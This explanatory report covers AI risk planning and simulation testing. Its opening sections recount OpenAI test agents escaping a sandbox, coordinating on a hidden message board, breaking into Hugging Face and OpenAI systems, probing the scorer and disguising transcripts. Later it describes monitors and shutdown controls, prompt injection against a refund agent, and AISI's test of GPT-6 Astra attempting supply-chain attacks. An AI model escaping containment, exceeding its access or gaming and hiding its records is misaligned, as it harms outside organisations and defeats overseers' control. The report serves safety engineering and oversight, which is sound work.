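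The behaviour had begun two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it needed. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a storage service, failed, and left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which needed a protein database, left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden connections.

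On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and recognised the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents continued until 4 July, when they overloaded Artifactory and took it down. While restoring it, OpenAI found the intrusion, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which the leaders handling the incident did not know existed. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

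A day later, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. METR estimates that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, that about 1,200 of them joined the board, and that they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent took on the job of coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials, already exposed online, for 14 Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the others.

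About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face's own servers, which began on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code in a single server process to having administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another storage company and broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud service. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

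Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alarm about odd activity on OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents, which by then had administrator access to one of its research clusters. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found among the agents' files and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

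The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents did this. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for the answers to the test, while METR concluded that most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. These agents already knew how to produce the flags, but had read that the scorer would also check whether they had found them honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar explanation and adds that the company's version of the scorer never made that check. The agents could not have improved their scores by attacking Hugging Face.

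Before acting, some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them stopped for that reason, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the message board and refused to take part.

METR's investigation is the best outside check on this story, but its scope was narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and, because there were so many long transcripts, left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only the days around the attack. The public has only OpenAI's account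 of the training runs in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network and the company's handling of the alarms, which were all out of scope.

### What the plan had missed

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Planners can't list unknown flaws, but they can assume that some exist and work out what would happen if an attacker found one. In this case, a weakness in one shared service gave agents both a way to communicate with each other and a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI now advises organisations to protect anything important with several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

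OpenAI also did not monitor the tests closely enough. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and ran them on much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A developer has to choose how strongly to contain a model before a capability test shows how much containment it needs, so the cautious approach is to plan for the highest score the model might plausibly get.

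The test itself also made misbehaviour more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent, and agents that spent longer on a task were more likely to start exploring their surroundings. OpenAI is now training its models to ask about an impossible task, as a person usually would, or to stop.

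The most avoidable failure was in the incident response. Staff saw signs of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but each time the agents were able to continue or start again. These dates support the headline of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which emphasizes the response. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June and treated the message board as a serious incident, OpenAI would have had two weeks to fix its systems before the attack on Hugging Face began.

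OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. This is hard to accept entirely because, even if the combination was rare, at least one part of it was becoming more common. OpenAI's own review of one of the training runs behind the model found that agents had probed the systems around them more and more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

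### Other tests that reached real systems

By early August 2026, disclosures had linked AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to security incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had accessed the internet and hacked someone else's system because an independent testing company working with Meta had made a configuration error. Precautionary deployment relies on outside testers. A developer that gives a dangerous model to a contractor depends on the contractor's network settings, so its security plan has to cover them.

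ITPro reports that companies admitted to several cases after the Hugging Face disclosure, including the hacking of an Australian government website. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that figure, and some of the incidents may not have affected anyone outside the company.

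Meta's case began with a simpler failure than the Hugging Face attack did, because the testing company had left a way out of the sandbox. Checking that a sandbox is closed before each run is tedious, but it takes much less effort than finding new flaws in software, so it is a sensible place for a developer to start.

### Isolation, monitoring and stopping a run

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training while it rebuilt its research systems. Model-written code in high-risk work now has to run inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. High-risk work is not allowed internet access, either directly or through another service, but it can use a store of saved web pages when the task requires it. OpenAI has also removed or strengthened the services that sandboxes share.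 The aim, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is to ensure that one compromised job or service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

Isolation is harder to maintain once staff start using a model for real work. The model may then have access to the wider internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's safety policy. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring.

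The new monitoring works in layers. First, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If they detect something suspicious, a second model reads the reasoning and the actions. An investigating agent can then read the whole transcript and decide whether to call a person. When models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training by trial and error and all testing. For Astra, it requires the monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

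OpenAI has published several figures for the new system. All are its own, and no outsider has yet confirmed them:

| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring | Roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored |
| Target for sending an alert | Within 30 minutes of the monitors surfacing a concern |
| Time responders have to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity | 30 minutes |
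| Longest delay between an order to stop and the end of model output | 35 seconds |
| Alert in a replay of the July incident | About 30 minutes after the escape, over 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face |
| Alert in a real incident in September | Within 15 minutes |

Monitoring adds substantially to inference, the computing work of running a model as opposed to adjusting its weights. For example, if a batch of tests takes 1,000 hours of computer time, monitoring it takes about another 200. This extra computing is needed only for the work that OpenAI monitors, and the amount varies a good deal between kinds of work. OpenAI describes the delays to its research as considerable but has not quantified them.

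If everything goes to plan, a serious problem should stop within about an hour of the monitors detecting it: 30 minutes for the alert, 30 for the responders and a few seconds for the shutdown. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so an hour would have been enough. Faster agents would leave less margin, and the hour starts only when the monitors detect the problem. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in the worst cases.

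The shutdown goes through a system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identity number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. When someone orders a stop, Control Room rejects the job's later requests. The 35-second delay exists because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking on every request. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail, so a fault stops the models instead of letting them run unchecked. Any research job that runs a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

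The replay is the most striking of these results, but it calls for some caution. Business Today reports that OpenAI tested its new monitors on the recorded activity from July, and that they raised the alarm long before the point where the breach occurred. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve how well its monitors spot that kind of behaviour, so they should be expected to do well on the replay, and the result is weaker evidence that they would catch behaviour they hadn't been improved on.

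September's incident is better evidence because it was new to the monitors. A model in training got onto the internet through an error in OpenAI's network settings. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The monitoring worked, but OpenAI needed it because its isolation had failed again, about two months after the July attack.

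METR is one of four outside organisations due to examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run, but how much they will be able to see is disputed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. These limits matter particularly for incident response. Nobody acted on OpenAI's early warnings in May and June, though not for lack of data, and to find out why, an assessor would need to read staff messages and question the staff who wrote them. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to give deeper access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

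### A plan for a company that only uses a model

The supplier of the shoe shop's refund agent keeps the model weights, so the shop does not have to protect them. The shop's assets are its payment system, its customers' names and addresses, and the key that lets its software use the model. Its likely attackers are fraudsters, a dishonest employee and anyone who finds the key in a badly stored file. The list of attackers should also include the agent, because it may do something harmful without being tricked.

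The first rule is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its job requires. OpenAI still counts this among the fundamentals after the July incident, along with isolation and strong authentication. The refund agent needs to see only the order of the customer it is talking to, so the shop's ordinary login system identifies the customer and passes on that one order. The agent cannot search the customer database. It doesn't need full addresses either, because a postcode is enough to discuss a missing parcel. If someone tricks the agent, they can then expose only that customer's order.

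The shop should also ensure that the model reading untrusted text cannot issue payments. Untrusted text includes anything a customer types, emails from couriers and notes in the order's comment box. The model has to process this text to do its job, and no instruction will reliably prevent the text from misleading it. The shop therefore lets the model request a refund but not grant one. The model fills in a short form with the order number, the amount and the reason, and the payment system checks the form against the shop's records. Suppose a customer who paid €60 writes that a manager has approved a refund of €400. The model may request €400, but the payment system, which receives only the form, will reject the request because the records show a payment of €60.

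A believable lie about a missing parcel can still get through, so the shop needs to log what the customer wrote, what the agent asked for and what the payment system did for every refund. The agent must not be able to change these logs. In the July incident, agents worked hard to disguise their transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale fakery in about 7% of those it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. If so, the logs stayed intact because the agents could not reach them.

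The shop also needs an off switch outside the model. A chat message telling the agent to stop is no use if the agent has misunderstood its instructions or is following someone else's. The switch should block the agent's refund requests at the payment system and send waiting customers to staff. If the switch or the checking software breaks, refunds should stop until someone fixes it. The wait will annoy honest customers, but they will still get their money.

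The plan names a person responsible for turning the agent off, with a telephone number and a deputy for nights and holidays. The person on call needs permission to do this without consulting anyone. A rule like OpenAI's helps, under which the agent is turned off if the person on call cannot show within half an hour that an alarm is false.

An early alarm can save a good deal of money. The shop normally refunds about €6,000 a day, or €250 an hour. If a trick spreads online one night and people with real orders begin falsely claiming €60 refunds at one a minute, a daily limit of €8,000 alone would let the payments continue for more than two hours. An alarm set at €1,000 of refunds in an hour would sound after 17 false claims. If the person on call then takes 30 minutes to check and turn the agent off, another 30 claims go through. The loss is €2,820, about a third of what it would have been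 without the alarm. Halving the response time would save a further €900.

The shop should rehearse this before launch, with a false alarm at an inconvenient hour, to check that the number is right, the deputy knows the password and the switch works. The plan should also list outside contacts, including the model's supplier and the payment company. If the logs show that the agent revealed customers' addresses, European data protection law generally gives the shop 72 hours to notify the regulator.

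## Simulation testing for rare events in self-driving cars

After assessing the risks and securing the system, a developer can test it in simulation, an artificial environment that imitates real use without its consequences. Such testing is most advanced for self-driving cars, whose worst failures are very serious and very rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the 2013 US road death rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles. A self-driving car could be several times as deadly as a human driver and still complete millions of test miles without killing anyone.

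### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same small chance, p, of failing on every trial, and that one trial does not affect the next. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

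p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. If none of the shoe shop's 5,000 simulated conversations had revealed a customer's address, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or about one leak every 17 days at 100 conversations a day.

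For a self-driving car, each mile is a trial. Dividing 3 by the number of deaths per mile with human drivers gives 275 million miles, the distance the car must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

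Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a car would have to drive to answer two harder questions:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures allowed) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
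| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the 11 billion miles in the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a car that is 20% better. With 5 billion miles, it would miss half of such cars, and people would go on dying in crashes that the better car might have prevented. If the car were only 5% better, the test would take 215 billion miles.

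The required mileage also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for a component, and at that level about 64 million miles without a fatality would be enough. But a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 50% chance of passing that test.

The report is ten years old, and safety engineers still argue about it. Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that it ignores two aerospace papers that had covered the same subject almost 25 years earlier. He also quotes another engineer, Phil Koopman, who calls the report dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in the same discussion, defended the report's conclusion but pointed out that the argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

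That assumption rarely holds, because developers update the software every few weeks or months, and a new version may fail where the old one did not. Strictly speaking, the count of clean miles restarts from zero with each update. A developer can argue that most of the software is the same, but that is an engineering judgement that the 3/n rule does not support.

In traditional safety engineering, a critical system may have to fail less than once in a billion uses. By the same rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion trials without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers make up for the missing trials by understanding almost completely how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at the system's behaviour by experiment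 and its inner workings are opaque. Simulation doesn't provide that understanding, but it lets developers run many more trials and choose what to test.

### How developers make scenarios

The simplest scenario is a replay of a real drive. A test car records its sensor data and the movements of every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian. The developer loads the recording into the simulator and lets a new version of the software drive. However, the road users in a plain replay don't react to what the new version does. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind carries on as before and may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Developers therefore replace some of the recorded road users with models that respond, which requires assumptions about how people behave.

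Ordinary driving recordings contain few crashes, so developers also reconstruct crashes from police reports, measurements and video. They simulate each crash with the self-driving software in place of one of the drivers to see whether the crash still happens. If the cars' exact speeds are unknown, they run the simulation at a range of speeds.

Developers then alter the details of a scenario, turning one recording into hundreds of tests, some of which end in simulated crashes that hurt no one. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The software takes half a second to react, and on a dry road the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs 19.6 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away, the car stops with more than 5 metres to spare. At 15 metres, it hits the pedestrian at about 18 miles per hour. On a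 wet road, where the car might slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 29 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian even at 25 metres.

A program can generate scenes that nobody recorded, either by combining road layouts, weather and traffic or by using a model trained on earlier drives. Developers have to check that these scenes are realistic. If a pedestrian appears from nowhere one metre in front of a moving car, no driver could stop in time, and developers learn nothing useful about the software from the crash.

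### Searching for failures

A scenario with ten details, each with ten possible values, has 10 billion versions. Even a fast simulator can't run them all, so developers use a search program. The simulator scores each run, for example by the smallest gap between the car and anything it might hit. The search program keeps the runs with the smallest gaps, changes them slightly and runs them again. In the example above, it would move the pedestrian closer until the car just failed to stop, at 19.6 metres. It would then repeat this with rain, worn tyres or a second pedestrian. Developers can also train a program to control the surrounding traffic and reward it for causing crashes that the car should have avoided.

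This is a good way to find faults, but it distorts the statistics. If 8% of the runs chosen by the search end in a crash, that does not mean the car will crash on 8% of its journeys, because the search is designed to select dangerous situations.

### Working back to a failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for this. The developer deliberately tests dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate over N runs, with each scenario drawn from q, is:

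estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of failure × p(x)/q(x)

"Failure" is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not. In this invented example, a developer runs 1,000 simulated encounters with pedestrians:

| Situation | Share on the road (p) | Share in the test (q) | Runs | Failures | Weight (p/q) | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view | 99.89% | 20% | 200 | 0 | About 5 | 0 |
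| Hidden by a parked car, dry road | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Hidden by a parked car, wet night | 0.01% | 40% | 400 | 80 | 0.00025 | 0.02 |

The car failed in 84 of 1,000 runs. The weighted failures add up to 0.03, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of 3 failures per 100,000 encounters. If the developer had drawn scenarios at their real frequencies, 1,000 runs would almost certainly have produced no failures, and reaching the same precision would have taken about a million runs. Importance sampling is therefore about 1,000 times faster in this example.

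That gain depends on the developer correctly guessing where the failures are. The car passed all 200 tests with a pedestrian in plain view, but by the 3/n rule its true failure rate there could be as high as 1.5%. Because nearly all real encounters are of this kind, a single failure in those 200 tests would have raised the overall estimate from 3 to about 500 per 100,000. The developer therefore still needs a very large number of ordinary tests, or another good reason to believe the car handles the easy cases.

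### How Waymo tests its cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. It began testing on public roads in 2009, and by the time of *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) its cars had driven over 20 million miles on them, mostly with a trained operator ready to take over. Even without a death, that distance could have ruled out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Waymo combined this driving with simulation and closed-course tests, where staff can stage dangerous situations with a real car.

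Waymo's own document, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), describes how the company uses the results when deciding whether to approve its system. Waymo reviews whether the system is ready for a new place or new conditions and approves it on the basis of agreed measures. It then monitors the cars on the road to see whether they meet those measures. The principle is to avoid "unreasonable risk", though people may disagree about what is reasonable.

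European and United Nations rules both take human driving as the baseline for safety, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). The EU rule ties the comparison to the conditions the car is designed for, such as certain roads and weather, but the UN rule, Regulation 157, does not. This matters because a car that drives only in good weather should have fewer crashes than the average person, who also drives in snow.

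A simulation allows a much closer comparison by putting a model of a human driver in the same situation as the car. Waymo made such a comparison after one of its taxis struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, a "significant reduction in impact speed and severity" compared with an attentive human driver.

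Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour removes nearly 90% of a car's kinetic energy, so early braking probably made a large difference. But the result of the comparison with a human driver depends on the reaction time and braking the modeller assumes for that driver, and on when the comparison starts. Starting when the child appears leaves out the possibility that a careful person would already have been driving more slowly past a double-parked car near a school. US federal investigators have opened their own inquiries into the collision.

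### The crash record so far

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for their crash record to be useful evidence in its own right. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company says its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and drastically reduces crashes with injuries. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company had put more cars on the road. The rate is the right measure of how well the cars drive, but the total also matters to people in Los Angeles.

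The confidence interval around such a claim depends heavily on the mileage. Human drivers in the US caused an average of 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. If a hypothetical fleet caused 14 over the same distance, its rate would be 82% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 90%, which is strong evidence of an improvement. The same mileage provides very little evidence about deaths, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 100 million miles without killing anyone.

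The human baseline is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes in ordinary driving go unreported. A self-driving taxi company whose cars record everything may report nearly all of its injuries and crashes, which would make its cars look worse by comparison. However, the national average includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall figure, and drunk drivers, with alcohol playing a part in 41% of fatal crashes. The average is therefore easier to beat than a sober, attentive person driving a modern car on the same streets. The baseline also changes over time, and the human death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

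Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, and most of Waymo's recent recalls have been for such behaviour.

### Faults that reached the road

For Waymo, a recall usually means updating the software, since it owns all the cars. It filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles that could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, lists 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on it when the regulator began investigating in May 2024. The new software reached the whole fleet in December 2024, two years after the first collision.

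A software update introduced the fault behind the next recall, in December 2025. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo also completed, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking it. These cars drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, when children may be crossing.

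Waymo deployed the new version widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had a fix. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone. A developer can guard against this sort of fault by replaying every recorded school-bus stop with each new version. The recordings need to run until the bus pulls away, because the fault would not appear in one that ends when the car has stopped.

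The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had failed, and that most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded section of a 40-mph road. The software could detect the water, but on faster roads it might slow down without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its bad-weather restrictions on its cars the same day and then recalled 3,791 of them. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

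Roadworks have caused the most persistent trouble. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones: one near Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Human drivers do not all share the same fault, but every Waymo car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next one to arrive probably will too. Seven cars that meet the same kind of cones on one day are therefore not the independent trials that the 3/n rule assumes.

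According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failing to recognise the zone. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. It resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

In November three Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It noted that the incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over earlier ones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It can return to California's freeways only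 when it shows the department that its corrections work.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where police direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

None of this shows that simulation is useless, because faults that Waymo found in simulation and fixed before release do not lead to recalls. The freeway case is still worrying, because by July Waymo had two months of evidence and knew exactly what kind of situation to test, yet its cars failed again four months later.

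### Three sources of error

A simulation can miss a fault because nobody thought of the scenario that would reveal it. One of the November recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An engineer could write a hundred tests with officers waving cars through and never think to block the car's view. Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a finite set of data cannot cover every event in a physical world of endless possibilities, so they expect systems to perform worse in real use than in tests. Altering scenarios at random helps, but a program can vary only the details that someone has included.

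The simulator may also differ from the road. For example, a real sensor may pick up only part of a chain, because chains are thin and hang in the air. Some simulators don't model sensors and instead give the driving software each object's position. The simulated car would then stop for every chain, and the developer would learn nothing about whether the real car can detect them. Small errors in the simulated physics matter too. Suppose the real car in the earlier example brakes 10% less sharply than the simulated one. If the simulated car stops just in time for a pedestrian 20 metres away, the real car would hit the pedestrian at about 8 miles per hour. Developers can look for such errors by staging the same event on a closed course and in the simulator and comparing the results.

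Lastly, the developer may have the frequencies wrong. If hidden pedestrians on wet nights are five times as common as the developer assumed, the failure rate in the importance-sampling example rises from 3 to 11 per 100,000, even though the car and the test results have not changed. Frequencies change whenever a service expands. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and greatly enlarged its service area in August 2026, so its cars now meet roadworks and floods at rates that Waymo could not have measured from its earlier driving.

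### Why driving is easier to simulate than conversation

Several features of driving make simulation testing easier. A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, and it obeys well-understood laws of physics. Most things it encounters fall into a fairly short list, such as vehicles, people, animals and road signs. Collisions are easy to recognise, so a computer can score millions of runs without human help. Developers also have long records of normal driving, which they can use to estimate how often events occur, and they can restrict a car to certain streets or to dry weather until they trust it in other conditions.

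A language model lacks most of these advantages. Its users can type anything, in any language, and a harmful answer may look much like a helpful one. Developers can build simulated users and tools for it, but they cannot use physics to predict what a user will do next. Frequencies are also harder to estimate, because some users search for a model's weaknesses in a way that pedestrians do not search for a car's. A fraudster who finds a prompt that works will use it repeatedly and share it, so a situation with a probability close to zero during testing can quickly become common.

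Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding an AI system with simpler, well-tested software that blocks dangerous actions. This is harder for a car than for the shoe shop, whose payment system can block such actions using only the order records. Software meant to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian has to detect the pedestrian, which usually requires AI too.

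## Simulation testing of language models and agents

To test a language model in simulation, developers imitate the people and software it would interact with. They usually do this with other language models. One plays a customer, another may stand in for the tools the model uses, and another grades the result. Developers can run thousands of these tests cheaply, but any of the imitations can be inaccurate, and the model under test may notice that it is being tested.

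### The parts of a simulated deployment

A simulated deployment needs a scenario, a simulated user, imitation tools and a grader. The scenario sets out who the user is, what they want, what the company's records contain and what the model may do. The simulated user is normally a second language model with private instructions, such as "you are in a hurry and have lost your order number". It replies to whatever the tested model writes, so the conversation can go in directions nobody scripted. Imitation tools accept the same commands as the real ones and return believable answers without moving real money. The grader, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, decides whether the run passed.

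*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation. The agents see the same tool definitions as in live use, but any tool that would change something returns an invented answer in the right format. Tools that only look things up, such as a search of the bank's help pages, can stay live. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software for reading the model's tool requests. They do not cover the bank's own systems, so they would miss a slow reply or an unexpected side effect.

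### An edge case for the refund agent

Suppose the shoe shop wants to know what its agent does when a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The simulated customer's brief is that she paid €60 for trainers, the parcel never came, and she wants her money today. The shop marks the parcel as lost in the imitation courier records. It also programs the imitation payment system to carry out the first refund and then return an error. One run might go like this:

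1. The customer asks for her money back. The agent looks up the order and sees that the courier lost the parcel.
2. The agent requests a €60 refund. The payment system records it, but replies that the request timed out.
3. The agent tries again. The payment system rejects the request, because the shop has forbidden a second refund on any order.
4. The agent takes this for a refusal. It tells the customer that the shop cannot refund her and suggests asking her bank to reverse the payment.

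A real customer who followed that advice might get her €60 twice.

Suppose a shop's agent refunds a customer correctly but sends the customer a wrong message about it. A grader that checks only the payment records will find one refund of the right amount and pass the run. A language model that reads only the conversation, with instructions to look for double payments, may notice two refund requests and fail the run for paying twice. The shop would then look for a fault in a payment system that works. To identify the error in the message, the grader needs both the records and the conversation, with a separate question about each.

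Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. In the shop's second simulation, 30 of 5,000 runs ended in a wrong payment. Suppose a language model grades the runs, misses one bad run in five and wrongly fails 1% of the good ones. It catches 24 of the 30 bad runs but also fails about 50 good ones, so it reports 74 failures, or 1.5 per 100. The shop's limit was one per 100, so the agent would fail the test even though its true rate was 0.6. Staff could clear the 50 good runs by reading all 74 transcripts, but they would also have to read a sample of the passes to look for the six bad runs that the grader missed.

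### Automated auditors and the Astra result

Writing thousands of scenarios by hand takes a long time, so testers increasingly leave much of the work to an auditor, a language model that runs the whole simulation. Anthropic published Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. A tester gives Petri a seed, which is a short description of a situation. The auditor then simulates the user and the tools, and it can rewind the conversation to an earlier point to correct a mistake or try another approach.

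*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used its own version of Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before the public release. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target uses. AISI wanted to know whether a model would attempt one against outsiders when told only to solve a security exercise on a few named machines. Models had recently done this to real organisations, including during one of AISI's own tests.

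An automated process wrote 100 seed scenarios. In each, the model was partway through a hard exercise, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. To imitate a long piece of work without running all of it, AISI began most runs with a summary of the work so far, like those agents use when their history grows too long to process. Claude Opus 5 was the main auditor, and AISI ran each seed five times for up to 200 turns. Other language models graded the runs, using detailed instructions that researchers had checked against their own judgement. Nothing in the simulation could reach a real system. AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, which would probably have stopped much of it.

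| Model and conditions | Runs that reached an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
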